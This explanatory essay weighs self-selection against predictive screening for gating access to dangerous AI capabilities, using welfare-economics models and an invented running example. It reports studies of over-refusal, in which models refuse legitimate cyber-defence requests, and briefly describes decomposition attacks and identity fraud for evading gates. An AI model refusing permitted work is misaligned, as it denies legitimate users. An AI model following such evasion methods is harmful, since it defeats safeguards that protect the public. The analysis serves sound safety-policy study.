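# Self-Selection and Predictive Screening as Ways to Control Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

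## What an access gate does and the two ways to sort applicants

Self-selection and predictive screening are two ways to decide who may use something that helps most people but that a few would use to do great harm. In artificial intelligence, this question arises mainly in biology and computer security, where developers of the most capable models restrict some abilities to people who pass a *gate*. A gate is any rule or procedure that decides who may use a restricted capability. Under *predictive screening*, the developer uses observed data to estimate how risky a person or request is, and admits or refuses on that basis. Under *self-selection*, also called self-targeting, access comes with a burden, and each person decides whether access is worth it. Public economists have studied the choice between these methods for decades because governments face it when they decide which households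 should receive welfare benefits.

A gate can lead to several levels of access, called *tiers*, each with its own permitted uses and entry requirements. For example, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes one tier for the general public, one for verified defenders, and one for specialists who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.

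### Why the text of a request is not enough

A capability is dual-use when it can serve both good and harmful ends. Software that finds flaws in a program lets the owner repair them, but it also lets a thief break in. In biology, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists drug discovery, vaccine design and enzymes for fuel among the benefits of the abilities the company was adding safeguards for. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that drug-discovery algorithms can also find new toxins.

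Harmful and legitimate requests are often worded identically. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. That person can ask a series of ordinary questions instead of an obviously dangerous one. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

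Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse legitimate requests when they have only the text to judge by. They collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague and evasive answers as refusals. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of those without that claim. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests without the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

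Those models are old, and their exact rates probably do not carry over to current ones, but the underlying problem does. An attacker can type "I am on the defending team" as easily as a defender can, so the sentence is weak evidence of who is asking.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another for identical actions, purely because the opening words differed. Since users can fake their stated purpose, they argue that a refusal policy should rest on a request's technical substance: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer demonstrates, how far it helps defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. This works well for requests that are clearly harmful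 or clearly harmless. For requests in between, it cannot distinguish two people who ask for the same thing, so the developer has to refuse both, serve both or find out who they are. Content analysis and gates are therefore better seen as complementary, with the content of a request determining whether the person's identity matters.

### Proposals for verified access before 2026

Finding out who someone is requires *verification*, a check that produces evidence about an applicant, such as their identity, employer or professional record. In 2023, before the current programmes began, Anderljung and Hazell proposed that AI developers borrow "know your customer" checks from banking and compare users with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US export restrictions. They also described a Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which a restriction may reduce good uses more than bad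 ones. They thought restrictions on capabilities were justified only where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and the restriction can be narrow.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a procedure for controlling access. The developer first decides which uses deserve access. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit protocols for risky experiments to a review board. The developer checks their government identification, searches terrorist lists and press coverage, and reviews their past queries. After admitting them, it watches for warning signs familiar from finance, such as a sudden jump in usage or a change in who owns the account. The developer can either give everyone the full model, with a permission check that triggers only when a conversation reaches dangerous material, or give the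 public a version without the dangerous ability and connect approved users to a separate one that has it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) briefly describes a similar scheme in which university virologists might pass.

Wybitul makes the fullest argument. Under his scheme, the developer sorts a model's outputs into categories, blocks the sensitive ones by default, and unlocks each category for users who hold the matching credential. Users need no credential for basic biology, an identity check for gene-editing laboratory protocols, and a biosafety certificate for the question about viral surface proteins. Commercial services sell identity checks for under $2 a person.

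Wybitul makes two claims for this approach, the first stronger than the second. The first is that where a model already refuses a request, offering verification can only help legitimate users, since they can ignore the offer. That seems right, provided the check stops attackers and the developer doesn't start refusing more requests because verification is available. The second is that adding verification where a model currently answers would affect at most 0.85% of queries, even if every question about pathogens required it. But this new burden would fall mostly on biologists, for whom such queries could take up a large part of the working day. Wybitul acknowledges that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that certificates issued by only some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere. He proposed the framework without testing it experimentally.

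### Prediction and choice in welfare programmes

Most of the terms for judging such schemes come from the welfare literature. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) describes how governments predict poverty where most people work informally and no tax office has a record of their income. Officials go door to door and record what each household owns, such as a refrigerator or a television, and what its roof is made of. A *proxy means test* is a formula that predicts the household's poverty from these visible assets, and the prediction determines whether the household is eligible for aid. Statisticians fit the formula to data from a separate survey in which people had no reason to lie.

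The prediction is imperfect, so it produces two kinds of mistake. In welfare, an *exclusion error* is a poor household that gets nothing, and an *inclusion error* is a better-off household that gets paid. For AI access, an exclusion error is a legitimate user whom the developer refuses or who gives up, and an inclusion error is a malicious user whom the developer admits. Loosening the cutoff reduces exclusion errors but increases inclusion errors. Using 82 variables for Indonesia and 72 for Peru, Hanna and Olken found that a programme reaching 80% of its intended households would also pay between 22% and 31% of the households it was not meant for. Better statistics can make this trade-off less severe but do not eliminate it.

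The alternative is to let applicants sort themselves by what they will put up with. An *ordeal* is a burden, such as time, travel or paperwork, that benefits nobody directly and is meant to discourage the wrong applicants. Zeckhauser (2020), in *Strategic sorting*, distinguishes ordeals from procedures that are merely annoying. A tedious telephone menu is not an ordeal if the clinic's savings in wages outweigh the burden on callers. His example of an ordeal is a long queue at a free clinic. People with minor complaints stay at home, and sick people whose time is valuable pay for a faster doctor. That leaves the patients the clinic wanted, who are sick and cannot easily pay.

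The queue sorted patients without using their medical or financial records, but it made everyone who still sought care wait. Economists call users *inframarginal* if they apply despite a burden like this, because they bear it without it changing their decision. Queues can fail outright when waiting is harder for some people than for others, as in Zeckhauser's own counterexample of a severely ill single parent with three small children.

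### Three effects of one requirement

Most entry requirements combine prediction with self-selection. If a developer asks applicants to upload a passport and name their employer, some people will not apply because it is too much trouble or because they object to handing over the document. The developer can use the information from those who do apply to predict risk, and can link their later activity to a name.

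A simple measure can have some of these effects without the others. A two-week waiting period discourages people but yields almost no information and leaves no trail. Secretly checking a billing name against a sanctions list yields information but discourages no one as long as nobody knows about it. Logging every query under a confirmed name makes users traceable, even if the developer never looks at the log before something goes wrong.

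A designer who aims for only one effect will usually get the others as well. In Kleven and Kopczuk's (2011) model of welfare, from *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits*, more rigorous screening can better identify the right people, but it also adds complexity that burdens applicants, and some eligible people never claim. The term *verification cost* covers the whole burden a check places on the applicant, in money, time, privacy or exposure to punishment.

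The risk of punishment can burden some applicants more than others. Anderljung and Hazell suggested that letting police with a warrant trace a model's output to its user would discourage further misuse. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, likewise want identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access for the most capable systems, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. An honest chemist who shows a passport gives up some privacy, while a poisoner who shows one may be giving up his freedom. As long as applicants show their own passports, an identity check therefore burdens the poisoner much more than the chemist, which a queue does not.

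### Where the comparison with welfare breaks

The most obvious difference is in the stakes. The Indonesian cash transfer that Hanna and Olken studied was worth about $100 over a year, and they point out that a payment to a household above the cutoff still does it some good. An inclusion error there wastes part of a small sum, and a well-run programme can absorb such errors. But one wrongly admitted user of a biological or cyber capability might cause deaths or shut down a hospital, and no number of correct decisions about other applicants would make up for that.

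Malicious applicants are also rare. The Indonesian and Peruvian programmes each aimed at roughly a third of the population, so there were plenty of examples of the target group to build a formula from. A developer is looking for a handful of people among many thousands, so even with a good test, most of the people flagged will be innocent.

Applicants adapt in both settings, but with different levels of effort. Hanna and Olken report that governments keep their formulas secret and adjust them every few years, and that in Colombia, as the formula became known, reported scores bunched just below the cutoff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recounts that when banks had to report transactions over $10,000 in a day, customers split their transactions across days and accounts until lawmakers made splitting them a crime. A household might hide a television, but an intelligence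 service or a criminal group can buy an identity, set up a company or recruit someone who already has access.

The last difference matters most for self-selection. Zeckhauser's clinic works because the people it is meant to serve gain the most from treatment and so will endure the most to get it. With dangerous capabilities, the person who gains most may be the one the developer wants to keep out. A ransomware gang could expect to gain far more from a year's access than a student or a small firm's only security engineer. An ordeal equally burdensome for everyone would then screen out the student and admit the gang. Whether malicious users value access more than legitimate ones is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies, since some malicious users, such as bored teenagers, may give up at the first form.

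### The running example

Applying every gate to the same population makes it possible to compare designs on equal terms. The population below is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of any developer's customers.

- There are 100,000 would-be users of a restricted capability. Of these, 20 are malicious and 99,980 are legitimate.
- Legitimate users value a year's access at anything from $0 to $2,000, evenly spread, so that any $100 band within the range holds as many of them as any other.
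- Each malicious user values a year's access at $50,000.

"Value" here means the most a person would give up to get access, counting money, time, privacy and risk. Someone who values access at $300 applies only if the total burden of applying is less than that. The $50,000 figure is the assumption most open to dispute. It describes a determined attacker with a profitable or ideological plan, which is a deliberately difficult case for self-selection. The number of malicious users is also arbitrary, although any realistic figure would presumably be a very small share of the total.

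### What kinds of evidence exist

The best-controlled evidence comes from welfare programmes. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment across Indonesian villages in which recipients were substantially poorer when households had to apply for a benefit than when they were enrolled automatically under the same asset test. Such trials show cause and effect, but nobody in them was trying to hurt anyone. Observational studies of benefit programmes add detail on which eligible people drop out, but are less certain about why. Gates on guns, pathogens, synthetic DNA and air travel are closer to the AI case because some people who try to pass them intend harm, but experiments on these gates are much harder to run.

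The most directly relevant evidence comes from AI itself, though it is also the most limited on how to sort applicants. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to a model for finding software flaws. Those firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that restricted access can be worthwhile, but because the firms were well known, it reveals little about how to sort thousands of strangers.

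Developers' documents describe what they ask of applicants, and some acknowledge the limits of these checks. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form for cybersecurity work, states that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It is hard to learn from a developer's records how much misuse the checks do prevent, because a malicious user who gets through looks like any other customer until an attack is discovered, and one who decided not to apply leaves no record.

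## Theory: when a cost of applying keeps out the right people

Economists usually object to rules that waste people's time or restrict their choices, because cash would leave recipients better off for the same money. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that a welfare programme can do more good with such rules, as long as they deter people who should not be claiming.

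Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a government that wants to help someone with low earning power but can see only what people earn. A more capable person can work fewer hours, report a low income and collect the same payment. They call this person an impostor. In their numerical example, the impostor can earn a wage of 2 and the intended recipient a wage of 1. If the recipient may earn as much as they like, the government can pay at most 1.25 before the impostor finds it worthwhile to cut back and claim. If the government pays only people who earn 3.6 or less, it can raise the payment to 1.575. The recipient then works less than they would like, but the larger payment more than makes up for it. Keeping earnings down to 3.6 is a much smaller sacrifice for the recipient, who would otherwise earn only about 4.2, than for the impostor, who would otherwise earn more than 10.

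An ordeal is the extreme case, since nobody benefits from the burden. Suppose a payment is worth 100 units of welfare to a needy person and 10 to someone else. An ordeal that takes 11 units from each applicant deters the less needy person and still leaves the needy one 89 units better off. But a mild limit on earnings does the recipient almost no harm, whereas even a short queue does some. An ordeal is therefore worthwhile only when applicants differ greatly in need.

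### The sorting condition

Let *v* be the value of access to a particular person and *c* what the requirement costs that person, both in dollars. The person applies if

*v* > *c*

or, equivalently, if *c*/*v* is less than 1. As a developer makes a requirement more burdensome, people with a high *c*/*v* drop out first. An ordeal therefore sorts well only if it is more expensive, relative to the value of access, for the people it should deter.

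When the payment is worth 100 to one person and 10 to the other, and the cost of applying is 11 for both, only the first applies, and the sorting comes entirely from how much each values the payment. The cost of applying can also differ between people. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a health programme that reimburses only patients who go into hospital. Most seriously ill people would rather be in hospital anyway, so the rule is no burden to them, while someone with a minor complaint would much rather stay at home. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions must impose "substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients", but concede that any workable set will let in some impostors and turn away some people in need.

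### Work requirements as a test of need

Besley and Coate (1992), in *Workfare versus Welfare*, worked out when a burden of this kind saves money. In their model, a government wants everyone to reach a minimum income at the lowest cost to its budget, but it cannot see what people earn or could earn. It can either pay everyone enough to lift the poor to the minimum, or pay a larger sum only to people who first do a set number of hours of unproductive public work. Well-paid people give up more earnings for each hour of that work, so a long enough requirement deters them from applying.

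In an invented example, poor people earn $5 an hour, everyone else earns $10, and the poor fall $100 a week short of the minimum. If the government requires 20 hours of public work, a poor person loses $100 in wages and so needs $200 to reach the minimum. Someone earning $10 an hour would give up $200 in wages to collect $200, so has no reason to apply. If 30 of every 100 people are poor, the work programme costs $6,000 a week, compared with $10,000 for paying all 100 people $100 each. If 60 are poor, it costs $12,000, and paying everyone is cheaper. Besley and Coate show that the work requirement is cheaper whenever the low wage is less than the high wage multiplied by the share of people who aren't poor.

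This is discouraging for access gates. A burden saves the most when the people it is supposed to deter far outnumber the people it is supposed to help. Nearly every applicant for dangerous AI capabilities is legitimate, so legitimate users bear nearly all of the burden. The budget comparison doesn't apply directly, though, because one malicious user can do far more damage than one wasted welfare payment.

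Besley and Coate also found that work requirements are less useful when the government can observe earnings, since an impostor then has to earn less to pass as poor. Good records can therefore partly replace ordeals. They add that if people are poor because they find work unusually unpleasant, rather than because their wages are low, a work requirement drives away the poor first and directs benefits to "exactly the wrong group".

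### Costly signals

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses differences in cost to explain why employers might reward education even if it taught nothing useful for the job. If capable people find it easier to get a degree, there can be a level of education that only they will bother to reach, which lets employers identify them. The sorting depends on this difference in cost. Everyone wants the higher wage, so if the degree were equally easy for everyone, everyone would get one and it would reveal nothing. David Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* adds that the information may be worth less to society than people spend on revealing it.

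An access gate adds little work for honest users when it relies on a signal they already have. A security engineer with ten years of published work can point to it in a minute, while an impostor would need years of work or a convincing forgery.

Signals lose their value when they become easy to fake. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who can see applicants' credentials and work history but relies on cover letters and similar material to judge the rest. AI lets some people produce impressive material with very little effort, whatever their ability. As applicants differ more in how easily they can do this, the selection rule that is best for society comes to choose almost the same people as a rule that ignores the material. An employer who doesn't care about the burden on applicants may still demand the material, and the burden of producing it can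 nearly equal the job's value to them.

A written statement of intended use, which some access proposals call for, probably has the same weakness. Qian and Yu's solution is to admit people with strong records directly and to offer the written route only to some of those who would otherwise be rejected. An AI developer might offer it to independent researchers with no well-known employer. But Qian and Yu assume that skill at polishing an application is unrelated to the quality that the employer in their model wants. An organised attacker may well be better at polishing an application than the average honest applicant.

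### Why a heavier burden can sort worse

*Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the Indonesian study, shows that even when an ordeal keeps out the right people, a heavier one will not necessarily keep out more of them.

In the simplest version of their model, a household with income *y* has to travel a distance *l* to apply for a benefit *b*. It applies if

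*δμ*(*y*)*b* > *τlαy*

The left side is the household's expected gain, which is the benefit multiplied by its chance *μ*(*y*) of qualifying and by a discount factor *δ*, because the money comes later. The right side is the pay it loses by making the trip, which is the time taken, *τl*, multiplied by the wage, *αy*. Richer households have a lower chance of qualifying and lose more pay, so no household above a certain income applies. Moving the office farther away lowers that cutoff, so only the better-off applicants drop out.

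This result depends on measuring the cost in money. A day's pay is a larger sum for a rich household, but losing it may leave a poor household without food. Travel time takes the same fraction of income from rich and poor, and if welfare rises with the logarithm of income, that loss hurts both equally. Any fixed cost, such as the extra food a person needs for a long walk, then makes the trip harder on the poor. Alatas and colleagues show that under these assumptions a longer trip can deter the poorest applicants along with the richest, or the poorest alone.

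The extra burden can also be greater for poorer applicants even when it is measured in money. Once a richer applicant has paid for the bus, an extra mile adds only a little time, while a poorer applicant has to walk it. Paperwork for AI access probably has a similar effect. A company with a compliance department can easily answer ten more questions, but an independent researcher has to answer them in their free time.

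Sorting also depends on how many people are close to giving up. Households have reasons for applying that are unrelated to income, which the model represents as random differences. In one numerical illustration by Alatas and colleagues, everyone with an income of 1 applies when the office is at distance 2, as do 37% of people with an income of 5. At distance 3, the shares are 69% and 31%. Poor people's application rate falls from 2.7 times that of rich people to 2.2 times. The rich people who apply at distance 2 have unusually strong reasons to, so the extra distance puts off few of them. In the field experiment, more distance screened out rich and poor in roughly equal proportions.

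An application process meant to prevent misuse could run into this problem quickly. The first form might deter people who are only curious about causing trouble. Any malicious users who complete it are likely to be determined, so each additional form would mostly remove legitimate users.

### Other tools and missing information

Even an ordeal that falls hardest on the people it is meant to keep out may be worse than some other tool. In *Screening Frontiers*, Yang (2026) examines when a government that can already set taxes should add an ordeal. The ordeal doesn't help if people with higher earning ability find it easier. If they find it harder, it can still be useless unless it also makes people's decisions to take part more responsive to a small tax cut.

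An AI developer could charge a fee instead of requiring paperwork. A $200 fee drives away the same people as paperwork they find equally burdensome, but the developer receives the fee, whereas the time spent on paperwork is lost. Where nobody charges a price, wasteful requirements can sometimes raise welfare. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) explores how they can also steer people towards different goods, rather than only shut some people out. For a developer, these goods could be tiers of access, since a user who needs only basic help won't sit through the checks for the most capable tier.

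Designing an ordeal well requires knowing who finds it burdensome. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) considers a regulator who could ration a scarce good by making people wait, but doesn't know how people's willingness to wait is related to how burdensome they find it. A person who waits for hours may need the good badly, or may just have nothing else to do. If the regulator wants the best result in the worst case, it should use a lottery with no waiting.

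### Complexity and hassle

Many burdens arise without anyone intending them as ordeals, such as the complexity that Kleven and Kopczuk trace to more rigorous screening. In one interpretation of their model, officials put each applicant through several tests, such as an interview, a document check or a medical opinion, and average the results. Each test is imprecise, and halving the error takes four times as many tests. More tests give an eligible person a better chance of approval, but they also make applying more expensive, and people have to decide whether to apply before they know the outcome. Someone who is neutral about risk applies only if

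chance of approval > cost of applying ÷ value of the benefit.

By the same rule, an unpredictable review is probably a bad way to keep out attackers. Suppose a review costs each applicant $60. A legitimate user who values access at $300 applies only if they think their chance of approval is above 20%. A malicious user who values it at $50,000 applies if they think it is above 0.12%. Uncertainty about approval can therefore deter the legitimate user without deterring the malicious one.

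Kleven and Kopczuk also count eligible people who never apply as exclusion errors. In their model, eligible people don't apply when their cases are hard to assess, perhaps because of a language barrier or because they don't understand the procedure. The government can avoid all wrongful approvals, but unless its budget is small enough to spend on a small group of clear cases, even the best way of doing so means that some eligible people are rejected and others don't apply. The best programme therefore usually accepts some wrongful approvals too. This is reasonable for a cash benefit, but a developer guarding a dangerous capability might prefer to lose more legitimate users in order to reduce wrongful approvals.

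Behavioural economists doubt the assumption, common to all these models, that people who don't apply have compared the costs with the benefits. People may not know about a benefit, may misunderstand the rules or may keep putting off the form. In that case, the ones who drop out are those with the least attention to spare, and they may need the benefit most. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015) reports an experiment with 35,050 US taxpayers who had failed to claim a tax credit even after an initial notice. They had left $26 million unclaimed, or about $740 each. Most of them probably had not decided that avoiding the paperwork was worth $740.

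A hospital's only security engineer could likewise need a restricted capability badly but never find time to finish the application, while a criminal group may assign someone to complete it.

### An ordeal when malicious users value access most

In the running example, each malicious user values access at $50,000, at least 25 times as much as any legitimate user does. To deter all the malicious users and still keep the legitimate users who value access most, an ordeal would have to cost the malicious users more than 25 times as much as it costs those legitimate users. Ordinary paperwork or waiting is very unlikely to create such a large difference.

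Suppose the developer introduces an ordeal that costs each applicant $200. The tenth of legitimate users who value access at less than $200 leave. These 9,998 people lose access worth $100 each on average, or about $1 million in total. The 89,982 legitimate users who stay bear a cost of $200 each, or about $18 million. The total cost to legitimate users is about $19 million, and those who stay bear about 95% of it. All 20 malicious users still apply.

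The remaining group is slightly more dangerous than the original, because malicious users now make up 1 in 4,500 instead of 1 in 5,000. A heavier ordeal makes this worse. At $2,000, only the 20 malicious users remain.

Even a lottery would work better than the ordeal. If the developer refused one applicant in ten at random and barred reapplication, it would turn away about 10,000 legitimate users and, on average, two malicious ones. Those legitimate users would lose $1,000 each on average, or about $10 million in total, roughly half the cost of the ordeal.

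These results depend on the $50,000 assumption. A real ordeal would deter malicious users who value access at much less than that, but those users would tend to be the least committed and probably the least dangerous.

### Requirements that expose the user to punishment

An identity check can do better than an ordeal because, as with the chemist and the poisoner, it costs more to someone who plans to do harm. If the developer also keeps a record of what each user does, the cost of applying becomes

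*c* = *h* + *pF*

where *h* is the ordinary hassle, *p* is the chance of punishment and *F* is how much the person would pay to avoid that punishment. Legitimate users have a *p* close to zero because they don't plan to do anything punishable. The formula fits easily into signalling theory. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Signalling (economics)*, recent work counts possible penalties among the costs that separate one type of applicant from another.

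Wybitul relies on this effect for material of moderate risk, where he expects identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators after an incident. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for identity checks on different grounds. An attacker has to get past them to gain access, and has to do so again if the developer catches the misuse and revokes access. This makes repeated attempts harder even if the police never get involved.

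In the running example, suppose an identity check costs each user $20 in money, time and lost privacy. The 1% of legitimate users who value access at less than $20, about 1,000 people, leave. The check costs legitimate users about $2 million in total, roughly a tenth of the cost of the ordeal.

Fifteen of the malicious users would have to apply under their own names. Suppose investigators would connect an attack to the right account 25% of the time, and would then get a conviction 40% of the time. Each of these users then faces a 10% chance of punishment. If each would pay $1 million to avoid being punished, the expected penalty is $100,000. That is twice what access is worth to them, so they don't apply.

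The other five have stolen identities or the backing of a government. A stolen identity might lead investigators to the thief only one time in a hundred, and a government can refuse to hand over its agents. Their chance of punishment is 0.1%, which makes the expected penalty $1,000, so all five apply. More careful checks would stop some stolen identities, but even banks don't have to be certain who their customers are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that US rules require them to form a "reasonable belief" about each customer's true identity.

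| Gate | Legitimate users who leave | Cost to legitimate users | Malicious users who apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | $0 | 20 |
| $200 ordeal | about 10,000 | about $19 million | 20 |
| $20 identity check | about 1,000 | about $2 million | 5 |

The identity check does much better, but its success depends heavily on the chance of punishment. With a $1 million penalty and access worth $50,000, that chance has to be at least about 5%. At 4%, all 20 malicious users would apply. They would also all apply if they valued access at more than about $100,000. Deterrence depends on the risk attackers think they face, so the developer has to tell users that it keeps records, and investigators have to catch people often enough to make the threat believable. Even then, the threat of prison may do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

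Mistakes by the developer or the police would also weaken the case for the check. If each legitimate user faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly suffering the same $1 million penalty, the expected cost of applying would rise by $100. About 6,000 legitimate users would leave instead of 1,000, and the total cost would rise from $2 million to about $11.6 million. Most mistakes, such as closing an account by accident, would presumably cost the user much less, but they could also be much more common.

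The check removes three quarters of the malicious users in this example, but probably a smaller share of the danger. Anyone who can steal a convincing identity or count on a government's protection is likely to have more money, skill and help than the 15 who stayed away.

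## Theory: predicting danger when it is rare and applicants adapt

A developer that screens by prediction combines what it knows about each applicant, such as their employer, payment details and past queries, into a *risk score*, which rises with the estimated chance that the person is malicious. It refuses everyone whose score is above a chosen *threshold*.

The *sensitivity* of a screen is the share of malicious applicants it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of legitimate applicants it lets through, so a screen with 99% specificity wrongly flags 1% of them. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, as with the cutoff in a proxy means test.

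### Why most flagged applicants are innocent

Suppose everyone in the running example applies, and the developer uses a screen with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged and refused | 19 | 1,000 | 1,019 |
| Admitted | 1 | 98,980 | 98,981 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged applicants who are malicious. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of all applicants who are malicious. Let *s* be the sensitivity and *f* the share of legitimate applicants whom the screen wrongly flags. Then

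share of flagged applicants who are malicious = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of applicants who are malicious and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are flagged. With *p* at 0.0002, *s* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.01, 1.9% of flagged applicants are malicious. The flag is informative, since it raises the chance that an applicant is malicious from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 54, but about 53 of every 54 flagged applicants are innocent.

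Even if the screen caught all 20 malicious applicants, their share of those flagged would rise only to 2%. For half of the flagged applicants to be malicious, the screen could wrongly flag only about 1 in 5,300 legitimate applicants, instead of 1 in 100.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same problem in software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the software flagged all 20 and only 1 in 100,000 of the harmless records, it would raise about 10 false alarms a day, a third of its total. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms well before most of them were false.

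The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) did this calculation for lie-detector tests of government employees. It assumed 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test more accurate than the evidence supported. A threshold that caught 8 of the spies also failed 1,598 loyal employees, while one that failed only 39 loyal employees caught only 2 spies. Failing the test is much stronger evidence of deception in a criminal investigation, where perhaps half the suspects are guilty. In one of the report's examples, 81% of suspects who fail are deceptive, compared with 0.4% of employees who fail the same test if 1 employee in 1,000 is deceptive.

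The National Research Council concluded that, if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. It added that medicine can use imperfect tests for rare diseases when a more accurate follow-up test exists, but that the polygraph has no such follow-up. An AI developer might have one, such as a call to the applicant's employer. If the follow-up misjudged 5% of the flagged legitimate applicants and 5% of the flagged malicious ones, the developer would refuse about 50 legitimate applicants instead of 1,000, and 18 malicious ones instead of 19. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if an attacker has invented an employer to get past both.

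The same choice arises after admission, when a monitoring system flags a user's behaviour. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes rules under which the operator waits before responding.

### What the refusals cost

The 1,000 legitimate applicants whom the screen refuses value access at $1,000 each on average, so they lose about $1 million in total. The average is this high because the score doesn't measure how much people value access, so the screen refuses those who value it highly as well as those who value it little.

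The $200 ordeal also deprived legitimate users of about $1 million worth of access, but it drove away ten times as many people, each of whom lost little. Most of its cost fell on the people who stayed. A screen that uses data the developer already holds costs those people almost nothing, which is the main advantage of prediction over ordeals.

The screen may wrongly flag some legitimate users more often than others, though. A virologist who studies dangerous pathogens probably looks more like an attacker than a student does. If the screen wrongly flagged only the legitimate users who valued access most, the loss would double to about $2 million.

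### Choosing the threshold

Let *r* be the chance that an applicant is malicious, *H* the harm from admitting a malicious user, and *V* the loss from refusing a legitimate one. Admitting the applicant causes an expected loss of *rH*, and refusing them causes an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*V*. The developer minimises expected loss by refusing whenever *rH* is larger, which means whenever

*r* > *V* / (*V* + *H*)

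If *V* is $1,000 and *H* is $1 million, the developer should refuse anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that limited resources can also determine the threshold. A developer whose staff can investigate 500 applicants might choose the 500 with the highest scores.

In the running example, refusing the flagged group costs legitimate users $1 million and keeps out 19 malicious ones. This is worthwhile if each malicious user would cause more than about $53,000 of harm. The people who pass the screen include one malicious user and 98,980 legitimate ones, whose access is worth about $99 million. If that one malicious user would cause more harm than this, passing the screen isn't enough to justify access, and the developer should withhold the capability from everyone or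 find a better gate. These figures count only the benefit to users themselves. If their work also protects other people, refusing them costs more, and the harm has to be larger to justify refusing the flagged group or withholding the capability from everyone.

Criminal courts weigh the errors differently. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* cites the maxim attributed to Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. By contrast, with *H* at $1 million, the developer would accept refusing up to 1,000 legitimate users to keep out one malicious user. The article also describes the legal scholar E.K. Cheng's view that courts should keep the risk to each innocent person acceptably low as well as maximise overall utility. That argument has less force here because a refusal is much milder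 than a conviction, although it could still end a researcher's project.

The formula also needs a realistic estimate of *r*. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) studies how governments divide aid using uncertain predictions of income. Under the paper's assumptions, treating the predictions as exact is never the best policy, because another rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. Yamin's alternative adjusts each prediction using the distribution of incomes across households and the precision of that household's estimate. In simulations for nine African countries, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as a standard rule with the same budget and predictions. A developer could likewise move an alarming score closer to the base rate when it is based on only a few days of activity.

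### When applicants change what the developer measures

So far the malicious applicants have done nothing to avoid detection. If they learn to look ordinary and the screen catches only half of them, 10 get in. Legitimate users still lose about $1 million, and only 1% of the flagged applicants are malicious.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) explains why a measure can stop working once decisions depend on it. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do at school, but if a school used that number to choose pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which a decision-maker publishes a rule and each applicant then decides whether to change what the rule measures. Applicants make the change if acceptance is worth more to them than the expense and effort involved.

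Some measures are therefore much more useful than others. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but deleting the link to malicious software defeats the purpose of sending it. When spammers adapted even slightly, a classifier that accounted for this difference was more accurate than a standard one. Similarly, an applicant for access can easily change a stated purpose, but a long employment record that the developer has confirmed is harder to fake.

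The decision-maker can also require a higher score than honest applicants would otherwise need, so that gaming isn't enough to reach it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average effort or expense qualified people would need to be accepted. In its model, any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the ordinary threshold also increases this burden. The burden can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap between groups widens as the decision-maker becomes more accurate.

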